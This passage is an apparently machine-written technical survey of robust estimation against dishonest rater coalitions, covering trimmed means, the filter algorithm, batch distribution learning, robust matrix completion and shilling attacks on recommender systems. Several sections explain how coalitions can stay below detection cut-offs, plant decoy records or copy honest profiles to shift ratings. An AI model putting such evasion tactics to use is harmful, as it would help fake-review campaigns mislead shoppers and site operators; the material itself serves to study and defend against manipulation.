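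The proof resembles the two-worlds argument. In the worst case, the number of honest "high" reports is n − k or k when the true answer is yes, and n − 2k or 0 when it is no. If the dishonest experts all report "low" when the answer is yes and "high" when it is no, the total number of "high" reports is n − k or k in both cases. The operator therefore can't tell from the count whether the answer is yes or no, even though the ideal forecaster knows for certain.

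The largest dishonest share an aggregate can withstand depends on the experts' accuracy and on the prior, the probability of "yes" before anyone reports. If each honest expert is right 80% of the time, the trimmed mean is optimal up to a dishonest share of 37.5% with a prior of 50%, but only up to 25% with a prior of 70%. Beyond the limit, the best rule ignores the experts and always gives the same forecast. At the same accuracy and a 50% prior, the trimmed mean's regret is 0.2 with no dishonest experts, 0.225 at a 10% share, 0.35 at 30%, and 0.5 at the limit, which is no better than ignoring the experts. For a fixed share, the regret does not depend on the number of experts.

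The operator also needs a good estimate of k. If 10 of 100 experts are dishonest in this example, discarding 10 reports at each end gives a regret of 0.225. Discarding none gives 0.28 and discarding 20 gives 0.257, so moderate errors in k have a limited effect on regret.

The result also depends on how the operator measures loss. Under squared loss, the best rule is still flat at both ends, but computing it requires knowing the prior and the experts' accuracy. An operator who knows neither can do no better than always forecasting 50%, even if every expert is honest.

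Guo and Kong tested their squared-loss rule by combining 100 image classifiers and adding dishonest ones. When the dishonest classifiers always opposed the honest majority, the rule beat majority voting and averaging, although majority voting came close. When there were few dishonest classifiers and they answered at random, averaging beat the rule.

Their most discouraging results apply when honest experts differ in how much they know and report probabilities instead of "high" or "low". Suppose one expert knows for certain whether a kettle is safe, while all the others know nothing and report 50%. A single dishonest expert can claim to be certain of the opposite. The operator then sees one report of 100%, one of 0% and the rest at 50%, whether or not the kettle is safe, so no rule can do better than forecasting 50%, however many experts there are. With m possible answers instead of two, m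 − 1 dishonest experts are enough to make the reports worthless.

Guo and Kong link this weakness to S, the most the ideal forecast can change when at most k honest reports change. Under squared loss, the smallest achievable regret is at most S², and it is at least αS²/4 if every combination of honest reports that can occur has a probability of at least α. An operator who wants one well-informed expert to be able to change the forecast must therefore accept that one dishonest expert can distort it.

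## Detecting a coalition from the whole record of each rater

The bounds so far apply to an operator who sees the ratings of only one item. Many raters score dozens of items, and a coalition that attacks several items leaves a pattern in its members' records that is not visible in any one item's ratings.

Suppose every rater scores the same d items, so each rater's record is a list of d numbers. (Real rating tables are mostly empty and need other methods.) The dishonest share ε is now a share of raters, and the operator wants to estimate the honest mean of every item. Accuracy is usually measured by the total error, the square root of the sum of the squared errors on the items. If the estimate for each of 100 items is off by 0.1 standard deviations, the total error is one standard deviation.

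### Why a median for each item is not enough

When honest ratings are normal with standard deviation σ, a coalition of 10% of the raters can move the median of one item by 0.14σ. If its members give all 100 items the top rating, they move every median by that amount, and the total (Euclidean) error is 1.4σ. For d items and a coalition that makes up a fraction ε of the raters, the total error grows like ε√d.

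The unavoidable error is much smaller than that of the item-by-item median. For a 10% coalition, the lower bound on the total error is 0.14σ however many items there are. The median's error is ten times that with 100 items and a hundred times that with 10,000.

Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* why the obvious alternatives fail. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the records, can also have an error of order ε√d. Tukey's median, which in effect combines the medians of every weighted sum of the items, has an error of order ε, but computing it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast when there are many items.

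Discarding the records farthest from the rest does not solve the problem either. Small departures on each item add up, so a typical honest record is about σ√d from the mean. Coalition members can place their records at the same distance, all in one direction, and move the mean by about εσ√d.

Two groups independently found fast algorithms in 2016 that avoid this growth. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, guarantee an error of order εσ√(log d) for normal data. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 2εσ for 100 items and under 4εσ for a million. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, removed the dependence on d.

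### The variance a coalition adds

Both algorithms depend on the fact that a coalition cannot move the mean far without increasing the variance of the records in some direction. A direction is a set of weights, one for each item, whose squares add up to 1. The operator can compute each rater's weighted sum of ratings, then the variance of these sums across raters.

Let D be the distance between the coalition's mean record and the honest mean record. The coalition shifts the overall mean by εD. Along the direction that joins the two means, the variance of all the records is

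(1 − ε)V₁ + εV₂ + ε(1 − ε)D²,

where V₁ is the variance among honest raters and V₂ the variance among coalition members. The last term grows with the square of D, so a large shift produces a much larger increase in variance.

For example, suppose 9,000 honest raters score 100 items like the one in the running example, where the mean is 3.9 and σ is 1.18 stars, and their opinions of different items are unrelated. A coalition of 1,000 raters lowers its ratings of every item by one standard deviation, so its members give 2.7 stars on average. Each item's mean falls by 0.12 stars.

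No single rating looks suspicious, since a quarter of honest raters give an item two or three stars. The variance of each item rises by only 9%. But with equal weights of 1/10 on all 100 items, the coalition's weighted sums lie 10σ below the honest ones, which adds

0.1 × 0.9 × (10σ)² = 9σ²

to the variance in that direction. The total is 10σ² instead of σ².

In this case the operator could catch the coalition by comparing raters' average ratings. If the members instead raise 50 items by one star and lower the other 50 by one star, their averages look normal. The variance still rises by 9 squared stars, or 6.5σ², in the direction with positive weights on the first 50 items and negative weights on the rest. The operator can find this direction by computing the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, a d × d table of how the ratings of each pair of items vary together. The top eigenvector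 is the direction with the most variance.

### The filter algorithm

The filter uses this calculation repeatedly. In the randomized version that Diakonikolas and Kane describe, the operator follows these steps:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of all the records.
2. Find the direction of largest variance. If that variance is not much larger than honest raters could produce, publish the mean and stop.
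3. Otherwise, score each rater by the squared distance of their weighted sum from the mean in that direction. Keep the scores of the most extreme share ε of raters and set all the others to zero.
4. Remove each rater with a probability equal to their score divided by the highest score, and return to step 1.

Each round removes at least the rater with the highest score, so the process must stop. Diakonikolas and Kane report that it usually takes only a few rounds on real data sets with planted outliers.

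The filter also has to avoid removing too many honest raters. When the variance in some direction is far above the honest level, coalition members account for most of the excess, and honest raters hold at most half of the total score. Each round is therefore expected to remove at least as many dishonest raters as honest ones. Since only a share ε of the raters are dishonest, this also limits the honest losses. With probability at least two thirds, the missing honest raters and the remaining dishonest ones together never exceed 6ε times the original number of honest raters.

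Once the variance is low in every direction, the formula above works in reverse. If the coalition has added no more than λσ² to the variance in any direction, and its own ratings vary as much as honest ones, it can have shifted the mean by at most

σ√(ελ/(1 − ε)).

The operator does not need to find every coalition member, because the records of those who remain either lie close to the honest mean or differ from it in directions that cancel out.

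In the example with 1,000 dishonest raters, suppose the operator stops at a variance of 1.5σ². The first round removes about 550 coalition members and almost certainly no honest raters. The second removes about 270 more members, along with about 20 honest raters. When the filter stops, at most about 50 members remain, and they shift the means by a total of no more than 0.05σ, compared with σ before filtering.

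Lai and colleagues describe how a coalition can try to mislead the filter. A few members place extreme records on both sides of the mean, in a direction unrelated to the real attack, so that this direction has the largest variance. The filter removes these decoys first and finds the real attack in a later round. Lai and colleagues use a different method, which discards distant records and then splits the space into a high-variance half and a low-variance half. The coalition can have moved the mean only a little in the low-variance half, so the method takes the ordinary mean there. It then repeats the process in the high-variance half until one direction is left, where it takes the median.

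Another version of the filter uses no randomness and lowers each suspicious rater's weight instead of removing them. It may need about as many rounds as there are dishonest raters, so it is usually slower.

### What the filter guarantees

The filter's error depends on what the operator can assume about honest raters. If their ratings have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's and the covariance is known, the total error is of order σε√(log(1/ε)). Achieving this requires on the order of d/ε² raters. If the operator knows only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction, the total error is of order σ√ε, and achieving this requires on the order of d/ε raters, up to logarithmic factors. These error rates match those for a single item, so with enough raters, a coalition can't raise the order of the total error by attacking more items.

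Diakonikolas and Kane note that a more elaborate filter reaches an error of order ε for normal data if the coalition can only add raters. If the coalition can also replace honest raters, there is evidence that no fast algorithm can improve on ε√(log(1/ε)), because statistical query algorithms, a broad class of methods, would need more than polynomial time to do so.

The number of raters matters because honest records vary by chance. With n raters and d unrelated items, the largest sample variance in any direction is about (1 + √(d/n))²σ². This is 1.2σ² with 10,000 raters and 100 items, well below the 1.5σ² cut-off in the example. With 1,000 raters it would be 1.7σ², and the filter would remove honest raters even without a coalition.

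*Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) shows that essentially the same algorithm works even if the operator does not know σ² in advance.

### Raters who supply a batch of ratings

Raters' records also help when they contain many ratings of the same thing, for example when a regular customer rates k separate deliveries by one courier. The operator wants to estimate the distribution of the courier's ratings (the share of each star value) and measures error by total variation distance.

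If every honest rater's k ratings are independent draws from the same distribution, the share of fives in an honest record varies by chance by roughly 1/√k. A dishonest record has to stay within that range to look honest. Suppose 80% of a courier's honest ratings are fives and each customer rates 100 deliveries. The standard deviation of the share of fives between customers is then 4 percentage points. A coalition of 10% of customers that never gives a five lowers the overall share by 8 points, but its records are easy to spot. If its members stay within two standard deviations by giving 72 fives each, they lower the share by only 0.8 points.

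Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, introduced this problem and allowed honest raters to differ somewhat. Let ω be the largest total variation distance between any honest rater's distribution and the one the operator wants. Their algorithm achieves an error of order

ω + ε/√k.

For each set of star values, such as fours and fives together, the method counts how many of each rater's k ratings fall in the set. It then finds a probability that could explain these counts for all but a small share of the raters, and chooses a distribution that agrees with all of these estimates. The number of sets doubles with each additional value, so the method is very slow for problems with many values, such as learning word frequencies, but five star values have only 32 sets, which is few enough to handle easily.

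Qiao and Valiant also prove that no algorithm can reliably get the error below ω + ε/(2√(2k)), even with infinitely many raters. Their proof is another two-worlds argument. Suppose ε = 10% and k = 50, and a courier gets either 49.5% or 50.5% good ratings. The two cases differ by 0.01 for a single rating and by at most 0.1 for whole records of 50 ratings. A 10% coalition can therefore submit records that make the two cases look identical, so the operator can do no better than publish 50%, which is off by half a percentage point. With one rating per rater, the same coalition can force an error of 5.6 points.

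The term ω does not shrink with longer records or more raters. The lower bound uses a case where all honest raters deviate in the same direction from the distribution the operator wants, so their ratings would give an error of ω even without a coalition.

Qiao and Valiant's guarantee requires a dishonest share below 1/900. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) extended it to shares up to 0.4 with an algorithm that is also fast when there are many possible values. The algorithm compares the share of each rater's ratings that fall in a given set of values with the median share among all raters. A rater close to the median gets a corruption score of zero, and any other rater's score is the squared difference. The algorithm removes raters at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores, until the total score is low enough. Each removed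 rater is dishonest with probability at least 95%. With enough raters, the error is of order ε√(log(1/ε)/k), which is close to the lower bound.

The constants in both guarantees are large. Pooling all the ratings gives a total variation error of at most about ε, plus sampling error. Qiao and Valiant's proof gives an error of up to 120ε/√k when honest raters all agree, which improves on pooling only if each rater supplies more than 14,400 ratings. When 10% of raters are dishonest, Jain and Orlitsky's bound improves on pooling only above about 5,800 ratings per rater. In their simulations, however, the algorithm did nearly as well as one that knew which raters were dishonest, even with dishonest shares of up to 49%. They chose the attacks and did not test the algorithm on real ratings.

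### Improvements from 2024 to 2026

Recent work has mostly extended these guarantees to harder settings, because the basic rates were already nearly optimal. *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (2024) notes that existing bounds for methods such as the filter are optimal up to a factor of √(log d).

Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026), in *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, combine the two kinds of record. In terms of ratings, each rater might score k hotel stays on d aspects such as cleanliness and service, and honest raters may have different tastes. Several popular methods, including ones that give each rater a single outlier score and drop the worst, can have an error of order ε√(d/k). The lower bound for the coalition's effect is ε/√k, so with 25 aspects these methods can exceed it by a factor of five, before constants. They prove that changing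 the penalty that pulls raters towards a common centre does not fix this, but that a method based on the filter closes the gap, up to logarithmic factors, in a wide range of cases.

Their method also estimates each honest rater's own tastes. The best possible error includes either the distance between honest raters' tastes or √(d/k), the error from using one rater's data alone, whichever is smaller. When tastes differ by more than √(d/k), pooling other people's ratings no longer helps much.

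Raters also differ in how many ratings they supply. For normally distributed data, *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination* (2026) groups sources that have similar amounts of data and derives the best achievable error from the groups, up to logarithmic factors. It also requires a limit on what anyone can learn about the people behind the data. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) aims for a similar kind of privacy in the batch problem while keeping the ε√(log(1/ε)/k) rate.

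### The bounded-covariance assumption

The filter assumes that weighted sums of honest raters' scores have a variance of at most σ² in every direction. This bounded-covariance assumption limits how strongly honest opinions of different items can be correlated. In the example with 100 items, those opinions were unrelated, but in practice some people rate most items more generously than others do.

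Even slight generosity makes the coalition much harder to detect. If honest ratings of any two of the 100 items have a correlation of 0.1, the honest variance in the equal-weights direction is

σ²(1 + 99 × 0.1) = 10.9σ².

The coalition's 9σ² no longer stands out by a factor of ten. If the operator again sets the cut-off at 1.5 times the honest level, the filter can stop while more than half of the coalition remains.

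The operator could subtract each rater's average from their ratings, which removes differences in generosity. However, a coalition that lowers its ratings of every item by the same amount would then look ordinary. More generally, any taste shared by a group of honest raters adds variance in some direction, so the filter may remove them as if they were a coalition.

The filter also needs each rater to have scored enough items. With a single rating per rater, the record adds no information. Chen, Li and Moitra (2019) observe in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* that an error of order ε is then unavoidable. A coalition with many accounts can exploit this by using each account only once.

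### What a coalition can do within honest variation

A coalition that knows the cut-off can choose its ratings to stay just below it. Suppose 10% of raters are dishonest, honest opinions of different items are unrelated, and the cut-off is a variance of 1.5σ². The coalition can then add about 0.5σ² to the variance, which limits the total shift to 0.24σ, or 0.28 stars. It can spread this shift over as many of the 100 items as it likes.

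| Items attacked | How far members lower each rating, in stars | Shift of each item's mean, in stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 25 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

The filter therefore protects well against a broad campaign but hardly at all against an attack on one item. Without a filter, a 10% coalition can lower the mean of an item from the running example by 0.29 stars by giving it only one-star ratings. If the members otherwise rate as honest people do, those ratings raise the item's variance to only 1.44σ², so they pass the filter. Copying honest ratings is easy on a site that publishes them, and the copied ratings do no harm to the other 99 items. The median resists this attack better, since it stays at 4.

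## Robust matrix completion against fake profiles in recommender systems

The filter algorithm needs every rater to score every item, but users of a real site rate only a small part of its catalogue. Most pairs of users have few or no rated items in common, so the operator often can't tell how similar their records are. This is especially a problem for recommender systems, which suggest products or films by predicting users' missing ratings.

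### Completing a table from a few patterns

Recommender systems can predict missing ratings by treating them as gaps in a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Matrix completion fills the gaps by assuming that a few factors explain the whole table. For example, if films differed only in how much action and romance they contained, a user's rating would be the film's action content times the user's taste for action, plus the same product for romance. Such a table has rank 2, and a table with few factors is called low-rank. X's Community Notes uses a related model to decide which fact-checking notes to show.

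A rank-5 table of 10,000 users and 1,000 films has 10 million cells, but about 55,000 numbers determine all of them. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2011), in *Matrix completion with column manipulation*, cite earlier results showing that a table of rank r with m rows and n columns can be recovered exactly from about r(m + n)log(m + n) randomly placed entries. Ignoring constants, that is about 5% of the cells in this example.

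Matrix completion estimates a film's content from its ratings, so a coalition of fake users can distort that estimate. Suppose an obscure film has ten honest ratings, and twenty fake users give five stars to both that film and well-known action films. The algorithm then classifies the obscure film as full of action and recommends it to real action fans, although the fake users are only 0.2% of all accounts. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, a few fake users badly skewed the output of standard completion algorithms.

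### Shilling attacks

A shilling attack inserts fake user profiles to raise or lower an item in a recommender system. Each profile gives that item the highest or lowest rating and rates other items to resemble a real user's profile. The first three attacks in this table follow the definitions in *Re-scale AdaBoost for Attack Detection in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2015).

| Attack | How the profile rates other items |
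|---|---|
| Random | Rates random items close to the average rating on the whole site |
| Average | Rates random items close to each item's own average |
| Bandwagon | Gives top ratings to popular items, and rates random items as in either attack above |
| Copied profile | Repeats an honest user's ratings and adds false ones where that user gave none |

Researchers usually measure the damage from fake profiles by the prediction shift, the average change in the target item's predicted rating, or by the hit ratio, the share of users whose recommendation list includes the target item.

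Early research focused on nearest-neighbour methods, which predict a user's rating from the ratings of the most similar users. O'Mahony and colleagues developed a formal framework for analysing how vulnerable these methods are and compared it with the behaviour of actual systems. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (2004), Lam and Riedl considered producers who lie to a recommender system so that it recommends their products more often than their competitors'. Yan and Van Roy reviewed later studies in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009) and reported that nearest-neighbour methods repeatedly proved susceptible to profiles that imitate honest users on everything except the promoted products. They also described how manipulation led Amazon to recommend a sex manual for gay men to people who had viewed a spiritual guide by a Christian evangelist.

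More elaborate attacks are not always more effective. In *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (2020), attacks using two general-purpose neural networks that generate imitation data did no better than the simpler random and average attacks.

### Errors that fill whole rows

Principal component analysis finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation in a table. A well-known robust version splits the table into a low-rank part and scattered errors. Its guarantees assume that every row and column contains some correct entries, which the method uses to repair the wrong ones.

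Every entry in a fake profile is wrong. If 100 of 10,000 accounts are fake, only 1% of the cells in a full ratings table are wrong, but they fill 100 entire rows. Those rows have no honest opinions behind them to recover, so the operator needs a method that can reject a whole row.

Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010), in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, write the table M as the sum of a low-rank table L and a table C that is zero except in the rows of fake users. (They put users in columns, which makes no difference to the method.) Their algorithm, Outlier Pursuit, looks for the L and C that minimise

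‖L‖∗ + λ‖C‖₁,₂, subject to M = L + C.

The first term is the nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values, which measure the strength of its separate factors. Penalising it keeps the number of factors small. The second term adds up the lengths of the rows of C, where a row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It favours solutions in which most rows are entirely zero. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty for treating a user as fake.

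Suppose 9,900 honest users and 100 fake users have all rated the same 1,000 films. The honest users belong to five taste groups of 1,980, and everyone in a group gives identical ratings, as do the fake users. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every record have the same length ℓ and let the records of different groups be at right angles. The operator expects at most 100 fake users, so Xu and colleagues' formula gives λ = 3/(7√100), or about 0.043.

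Keeping a group of g identical records in L adds ℓ√g to the nuclear norm. Moving the group to C costs λgℓ instead.

| Group | Cost of keeping it in L | Cost of moving it to C |
|---|---|---|
| 1,980 honest users | 44.5ℓ | 84.9ℓ |
| 100 fake users | 10.0ℓ | 4.3ℓ |

The solution with the lowest total penalty keeps the honest groups and moves the fake users to C, which exposes them. The penalty for keeping a group equals the penalty for moving it to C when the group has 1/λ² users, here 544. An honest group of 300 people with unusual tastes would therefore be moved to C, while a coalition of 600 fake users would pass as a genuine taste group. Allowing for more fake users requires a lower λ, which raises the size an honest group needs to stay out of C.

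### How the tolerated share falls with rank

Xu and colleagues prove that Outlier Pursuit finds the honest taste patterns exactly, and identifies every fake user whose record does not fit them, whenever

ε/(1 − ε) ≤ 9/(121μr).

The rank of the honest ratings is r, and μ measures how unevenly patterns in these ratings depend on individual users. The value of μ is 1 when every honest user matters equally, and it grows when a pattern depends on a few users. The condition rules out honest users with unique tastes, since no method could tell them apart from fake ones. In the example above, the left-hand side of the condition is 0.0101 and the right-hand side is 0.0149, so the guarantee applies.

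For ratings of rank r, no algorithm can work once the dishonest share reaches 1/(r + 1). Suppose the honest users form r equal groups with unrelated tastes, and the coalition fabricates one more group of the same size. Any r of the r + 1 groups could then be the honest ones. With rank 1, the limit is one-half, so handling a dishonest majority requires extra information, such as a few verified ratings.

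| Rank | Guaranteed recovery up to (μ = 1) | Impossible from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 50% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 4.8% |

Both limits fall roughly in proportion to the rank, so a site whose users have more varied tastes can tolerate fewer fake ones.

Exact recovery also assumes that honest ratings follow the patterns perfectly, which star ratings never do. Xu and colleagues give a version for noisy data, but its error bound grows with the square root of the number of accounts. With 10,000 accounts and honest ratings that typically differ from the patterns by half a star, the bound is wider than the five-star scale. For real ratings, the theorems are better evidence of how the limit depends on rank than of any particular level of safety.

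### When most ratings are missing

Chen and colleagues extend the method to tables with missing ratings in an algorithm called Manipulator Pursuit. The split into L and C now must match only the ratings that users gave. Since a fake user can rate thousands of items to gain influence, the algorithm first discards ratings at random from users with more than a set number.

Let p be the share of all items that each honest user rates. If the numbers of users and items are similar, the algorithm succeeds with high probability as long as p is large enough and the number of fake users per honest user is below a constant times

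p/((μr)^1.5 log³(m + n)).

Any algorithm will provably fail to find the correct patterns with probability at least 1/16 if there are 2p/(μr) or more fake users per honest user. On a site with 10,000 honest users and 10,000 items, where honest users rate 100 items each and μr = 5, 40 fake users are enough.

The coalition's 40 ratings are fewer than the 100 honest ratings that a typical item receives, but with five equal taste groups, only about 20 of those honest ratings come from any one group. The coalition can copy that group's tastes on every other item and rate the target differently, so the operator cannot tell which ratings of the target reflect the group's real opinion. Matrix completion needs more honest ratings than a median does because it estimates a separate opinion for each group.

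The positive guarantee is much weaker than this limit. In the same example, its formula gives about 0.009 fake users before multiplying by an unspecified constant, so the constant would have to be above 100 for the theorem to cover even one. In simulations where the false profiles were random and unrelated to each other, the algorithm recovered the honest patterns even when fake users outnumbered honest ones, but a coalition has no reason to submit random profiles.

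Two assumptions also favour the operator. Honest users must rate a random selection of items, whereas real people choose what to watch and buy. The coalition's ratings must be independent of which items the honest users rated, which excludes the all-knowing coalition assumed in the standard analysis. Chen and colleagues conjecture that their result holds without this second assumption, although their proof needs it.

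Fake users can shift an item's average score even when the algorithm succeeds. A fake user whose ratings fit a real taste pattern does not distort the completed table, so the algorithm need not remove that user. Suppose 50 fans give an item five stars and 50 critics give it one, for a mean of 3. If 25 fake users copy the critics' ratings, the taste patterns stay the same, but the mean of all 125 ratings falls to 2.6.

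### Workers who answer the same questions

Estimating each rater's reliability leads to a simpler table, of rank 1. In *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, Ma and Olshevsky (2020) consider workers who label data, for example by saying whether a review is positive. They use the standard Dawid-Skene model, in which each honest worker has a fixed probability of being right and makes mistakes independently of the others.

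For yes-or-no questions, a worker's skill can be defined as twice the probability of being right, minus 1. A perfect worker has skill 1 and a guesser has skill 0. Two workers who are right 90% and 80% of the time have skills of 0.8 and 0.6, and they give the same answer 74% of the time. Twice 0.74, minus 1, is 0.48, which is the product of their skills. The table of these rescaled agreement rates for every pair of workers therefore has rank 1. The operator can work out the skills from this table without knowing any correct answers, then give better workers more weight in the vote.

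A dishonest worker corrupts an entire row and column of the table of agreement between workers. Ma and Olshevsky's algorithm, M-MSR, repeatedly re-estimates each worker's skill. It divides the worker's agreement with each co-worker by the current estimate of that co-worker's skill, discards up to F of the highest and up to F of the lowest results, and averages the rest. This is another trimmed mean, taken over estimates of a worker's skill instead of ratings of an item.

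Whether M-MSR works depends on which entries of the table the operator knows. The table can be drawn as a graph with a node for each row and column and a line for each known entry. If no node has more than F corrupted neighbours, M-MSR recovers the skills of all honest workers if and only if the graph is (2F + 1)-robust. This means that for any two separate groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with 2F + 1 or more neighbours outside its own group. After the algorithm discards 2F of that node's values, at least one value from outside the group remains.

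If the operator pairs n workers at random, so that each possible entry is known with probability p, the algorithm succeeds with a probability that approaches 1 when p is slightly above

(log n + 2F log log n)/n.

Slightly below that level, every algorithm in a natural class fails. If a share β of the workers is dishonest, F is about βpn, and the condition can hold only when β is below 1/(2 log log n). No fixed share is therefore safe as the number of workers grows without limit, but the threshold falls so slowly that it is still about 16% with ten billion workers. This figure applies when dishonest workers are spread evenly among everyone's co-workers. Ma and Olshevsky warn that on review sites, where people choose what to rate, a sparse graph may leave the algorithm open to even a few dishonest raters. They suggest that a site could add links by asking users to rate particular items.

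M-MSR had the lowest error of all the methods tested on 16 of 17 public crowdsourcing data sets in which randomly chosen workers were replaced with adversarial ones. The exception was a data set whose ordinary workers were unreliable. On several large data sets, M-MSR was the only method that coped with corruption of about half the workers, far more than the level guaranteed by the theory. The corrupted workers were chosen at random, though, so the experiments did not test a worst-case coalition. In simulations, the most damaging adversaries occupied central positions in the graph, coordinated closely, and gave the right answer some of the time, but less than half. Without any adversaries, M-MSR was not always the best method.

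### Nearest neighbours and linear methods

Some prediction methods limit a coalition's effect without trying to identify its members. Yan and Van Roy study what happens as a user rates more products and the system has more evidence about that user's tastes.

They begin with an example in which nearest-neighbour methods fail. Suppose every honest user likes the odd-numbered products and dislikes the even-numbered ones, but each has rated only some of them. The coalition supplies half of all profiles by copying every honest one and filling its gaps with the opposite opinion. For an odd-numbered product, a new user's nearest neighbours are then three equally large groups: honest users who rated it, false profiles copied from those users, and false profiles copied from honest users who skipped it. The last group gives the wrong rating, so the system predicts 2/3 instead of 1 on a scale from 0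 to 1. However many products the new user rates, the false profiles match those ratings as well as the true ones, and the root-mean-square error stays at 0.24.

A method is linear if the model it learns from honest and false profiles together is a weighted average of the models it would learn from each set alone. If a share ε of the profiles is false, the combined model gives any sequence of ratings at least 1 − ε times the probability that the honest model gives it. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is therefore at most ln(1/(1 − ε)), however long the sequence is. Spreading this fixed total over a user's first k ratings limits the root-mean-square change in the predictions to

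√(ln(1/(1 − ε))/(2k)).

The bound holds for any coalition, even one that knows the algorithm and all the honest ratings. If 10% of profiles are false, the bound falls to about 0.05 once a user has rated 21 products. Yan and Van Roy give the example of a system that correctly predicts whether users like a product 80% of the time. If it asked new users to rate 21 products before showing them recommendations, it could keep its accuracy at 75% or better on average. Asymptotically linear methods, which behave like linear ones once they have enough data, satisfy nearly the same bound.

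The protection applies to the average over all the products a user rates, and Yan and Van Roy say it does not cover any single product. If a 10% coalition concentrated its whole effect on one film, as a seller promoting that film would want to, the bound would allow a change of 0.23 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 0.9 stars.

They also tested the methods on Netflix users' ratings of 500 films. They treated 4,000 users as honest and added enough false profiles to make up 10%, 30% or 50% of the total. The false profiles gave half the films the top rating and drew their other ratings at random from each film's honest ones. After a user had rated many films, the false profiles changed the predictions of a linear method and an asymptotically linear one much less than those of a nearest-neighbour method. For the first two methods, the change stayed below the theoretical bound throughout. With half the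 profiles false and 40 ratings per user, that bound is about 0.37 stars. These two methods were also more accurate than the nearest-neighbour method for users with long histories, although none matched Netflix's own system.

### Generated profiles and feedback buttons

Recent attacks produce more realistic false profiles. Qiao, Chen and Yuan (2025), in *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion*, generate varied fake users with a diffusion model, the kind of neural network many image generators use, and argue that earlier attacks led researchers to underestimate the threat. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, use a central program to direct a group of software agents that switch roles during a campaign. They report that their attack promoted the target more than strong earlier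 attacks with the same budget, made detectors less effective, and did less harm to ordinary recommendations. Users are less likely to notice a campaign that leaves other recommendations intact.

Language models can also help detect fake profiles. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) first uses lightweight behavioural checks to pick out suspicious users, then has a language model judge whether the titles and descriptions of the items they rated make sense together. The method worked against six types of attack and some that it was not trained on. Because it uses item text as well as ratings, it may catch a profile whose ratings look ordinary.

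Real users with no hostile intent can also coordinate to shift recommendations. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024), fans promote a song by changing its position in their own playlists. According to ELLIS's *Applications of algorithmic collective action*, groups controlling less than 0.01% of the training data could get a song up to 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the data. Recommendations of other songs were largely unaffected. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) finds that a large group of users can improve recommendations for people with niche tastes by deliberately rating niche items, with very little effect on the system's overall accuracy.

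A coalition can also act through feedback buttons. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) examines recommender systems that hide any item a user seems too likely to mark "Not Interested". The operator uses past button presses to set one threshold for the whole site, so that the expected share of unwanted items stays below a chosen limit. If a coalition presses the button often, the measured share rises and the system hides more items from everyone. The guarantee still holds, and even becomes stricter, but the recommendations get worse.

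In a study using data from the video platform Kuaishou, a coalition of 1% of users could lower other users' recommendation quality by up to 20%, as measured by nDCG, which gives more credit for placing relevant items near the top of a list. Forty users, each reporting at most 1% of the items they saw, could be enough. The coalition is effective because honest users report only about 0.002% of items. If 1% of users report 1% of what they see, they add 0.01 percentage points to the site's average report rate, five times the honest rate.

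The coalition could not suppress a particular group of items, because the threshold does not depend on an item's group. In these experiments the operator recalculated only the threshold, so retraining the recommender on the false reports might give the coalition more control. De Toni and colleagues propose calculating a separate threshold for each user from that user's own reports, which in their tests reduced the harm a coalition could do to other users.

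## Lists of candidate scores when honest raters are a minority

The guarantees so far assume that honest raters outnumber the coalition. Once the honest share α = 1 − ε falls to one half or below, no rule can guarantee a single score close to the honest mean, but list-decodable estimation can still give the operator a short list of scores, at least one of which is close. Charikar and colleagues define a list-decodable algorithm as one that returns at most m answers and guarantees that at least one is within a tolerance η of the truth.

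*List Learning with Attribute Noise* (Cheraghchi, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea of returning a list to coding theory. In the late 1950s, Peter Elias and John Wozencraft considered messages so garbled that several originals could have produced them, and had the decoder return all of those originals. In 2008, Balcan, Blum and Vempala applied lists to clustering, with an algorithm that returns a few ways of grouping the data, one of them good. Their method tolerated only a small share of false data, and its lists became enormous when each record contained many numbers, but Charikar and colleagues removed both limits.

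### One item and three clusters

Suppose 100 people rate a kettle, and the operator believes that at least 30 of them are honest and that honest buyers all give the same rating. The ratings are 32 ones, 33 threes and 35 fives. If the operator is right, the honest score must be a value that at least 30 people chose, which here means 1, 3 or 5. The list of candidates can never be longer than three, because four would take at least 120 ratings. In general, at most 1/α separate groups can each hold a share α of the ratings.

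Honest ratings usually vary a little. If they all lie within some interval of width w, the operator can look for an interval of that width containing at least 30 ratings, set those ratings aside, and repeat until no such interval is left. This finds at most three intervals. The honest interval must share a rating with one of them, or the operator would have found it too, so the honest mean is within 1.5w of that interval's midpoint.

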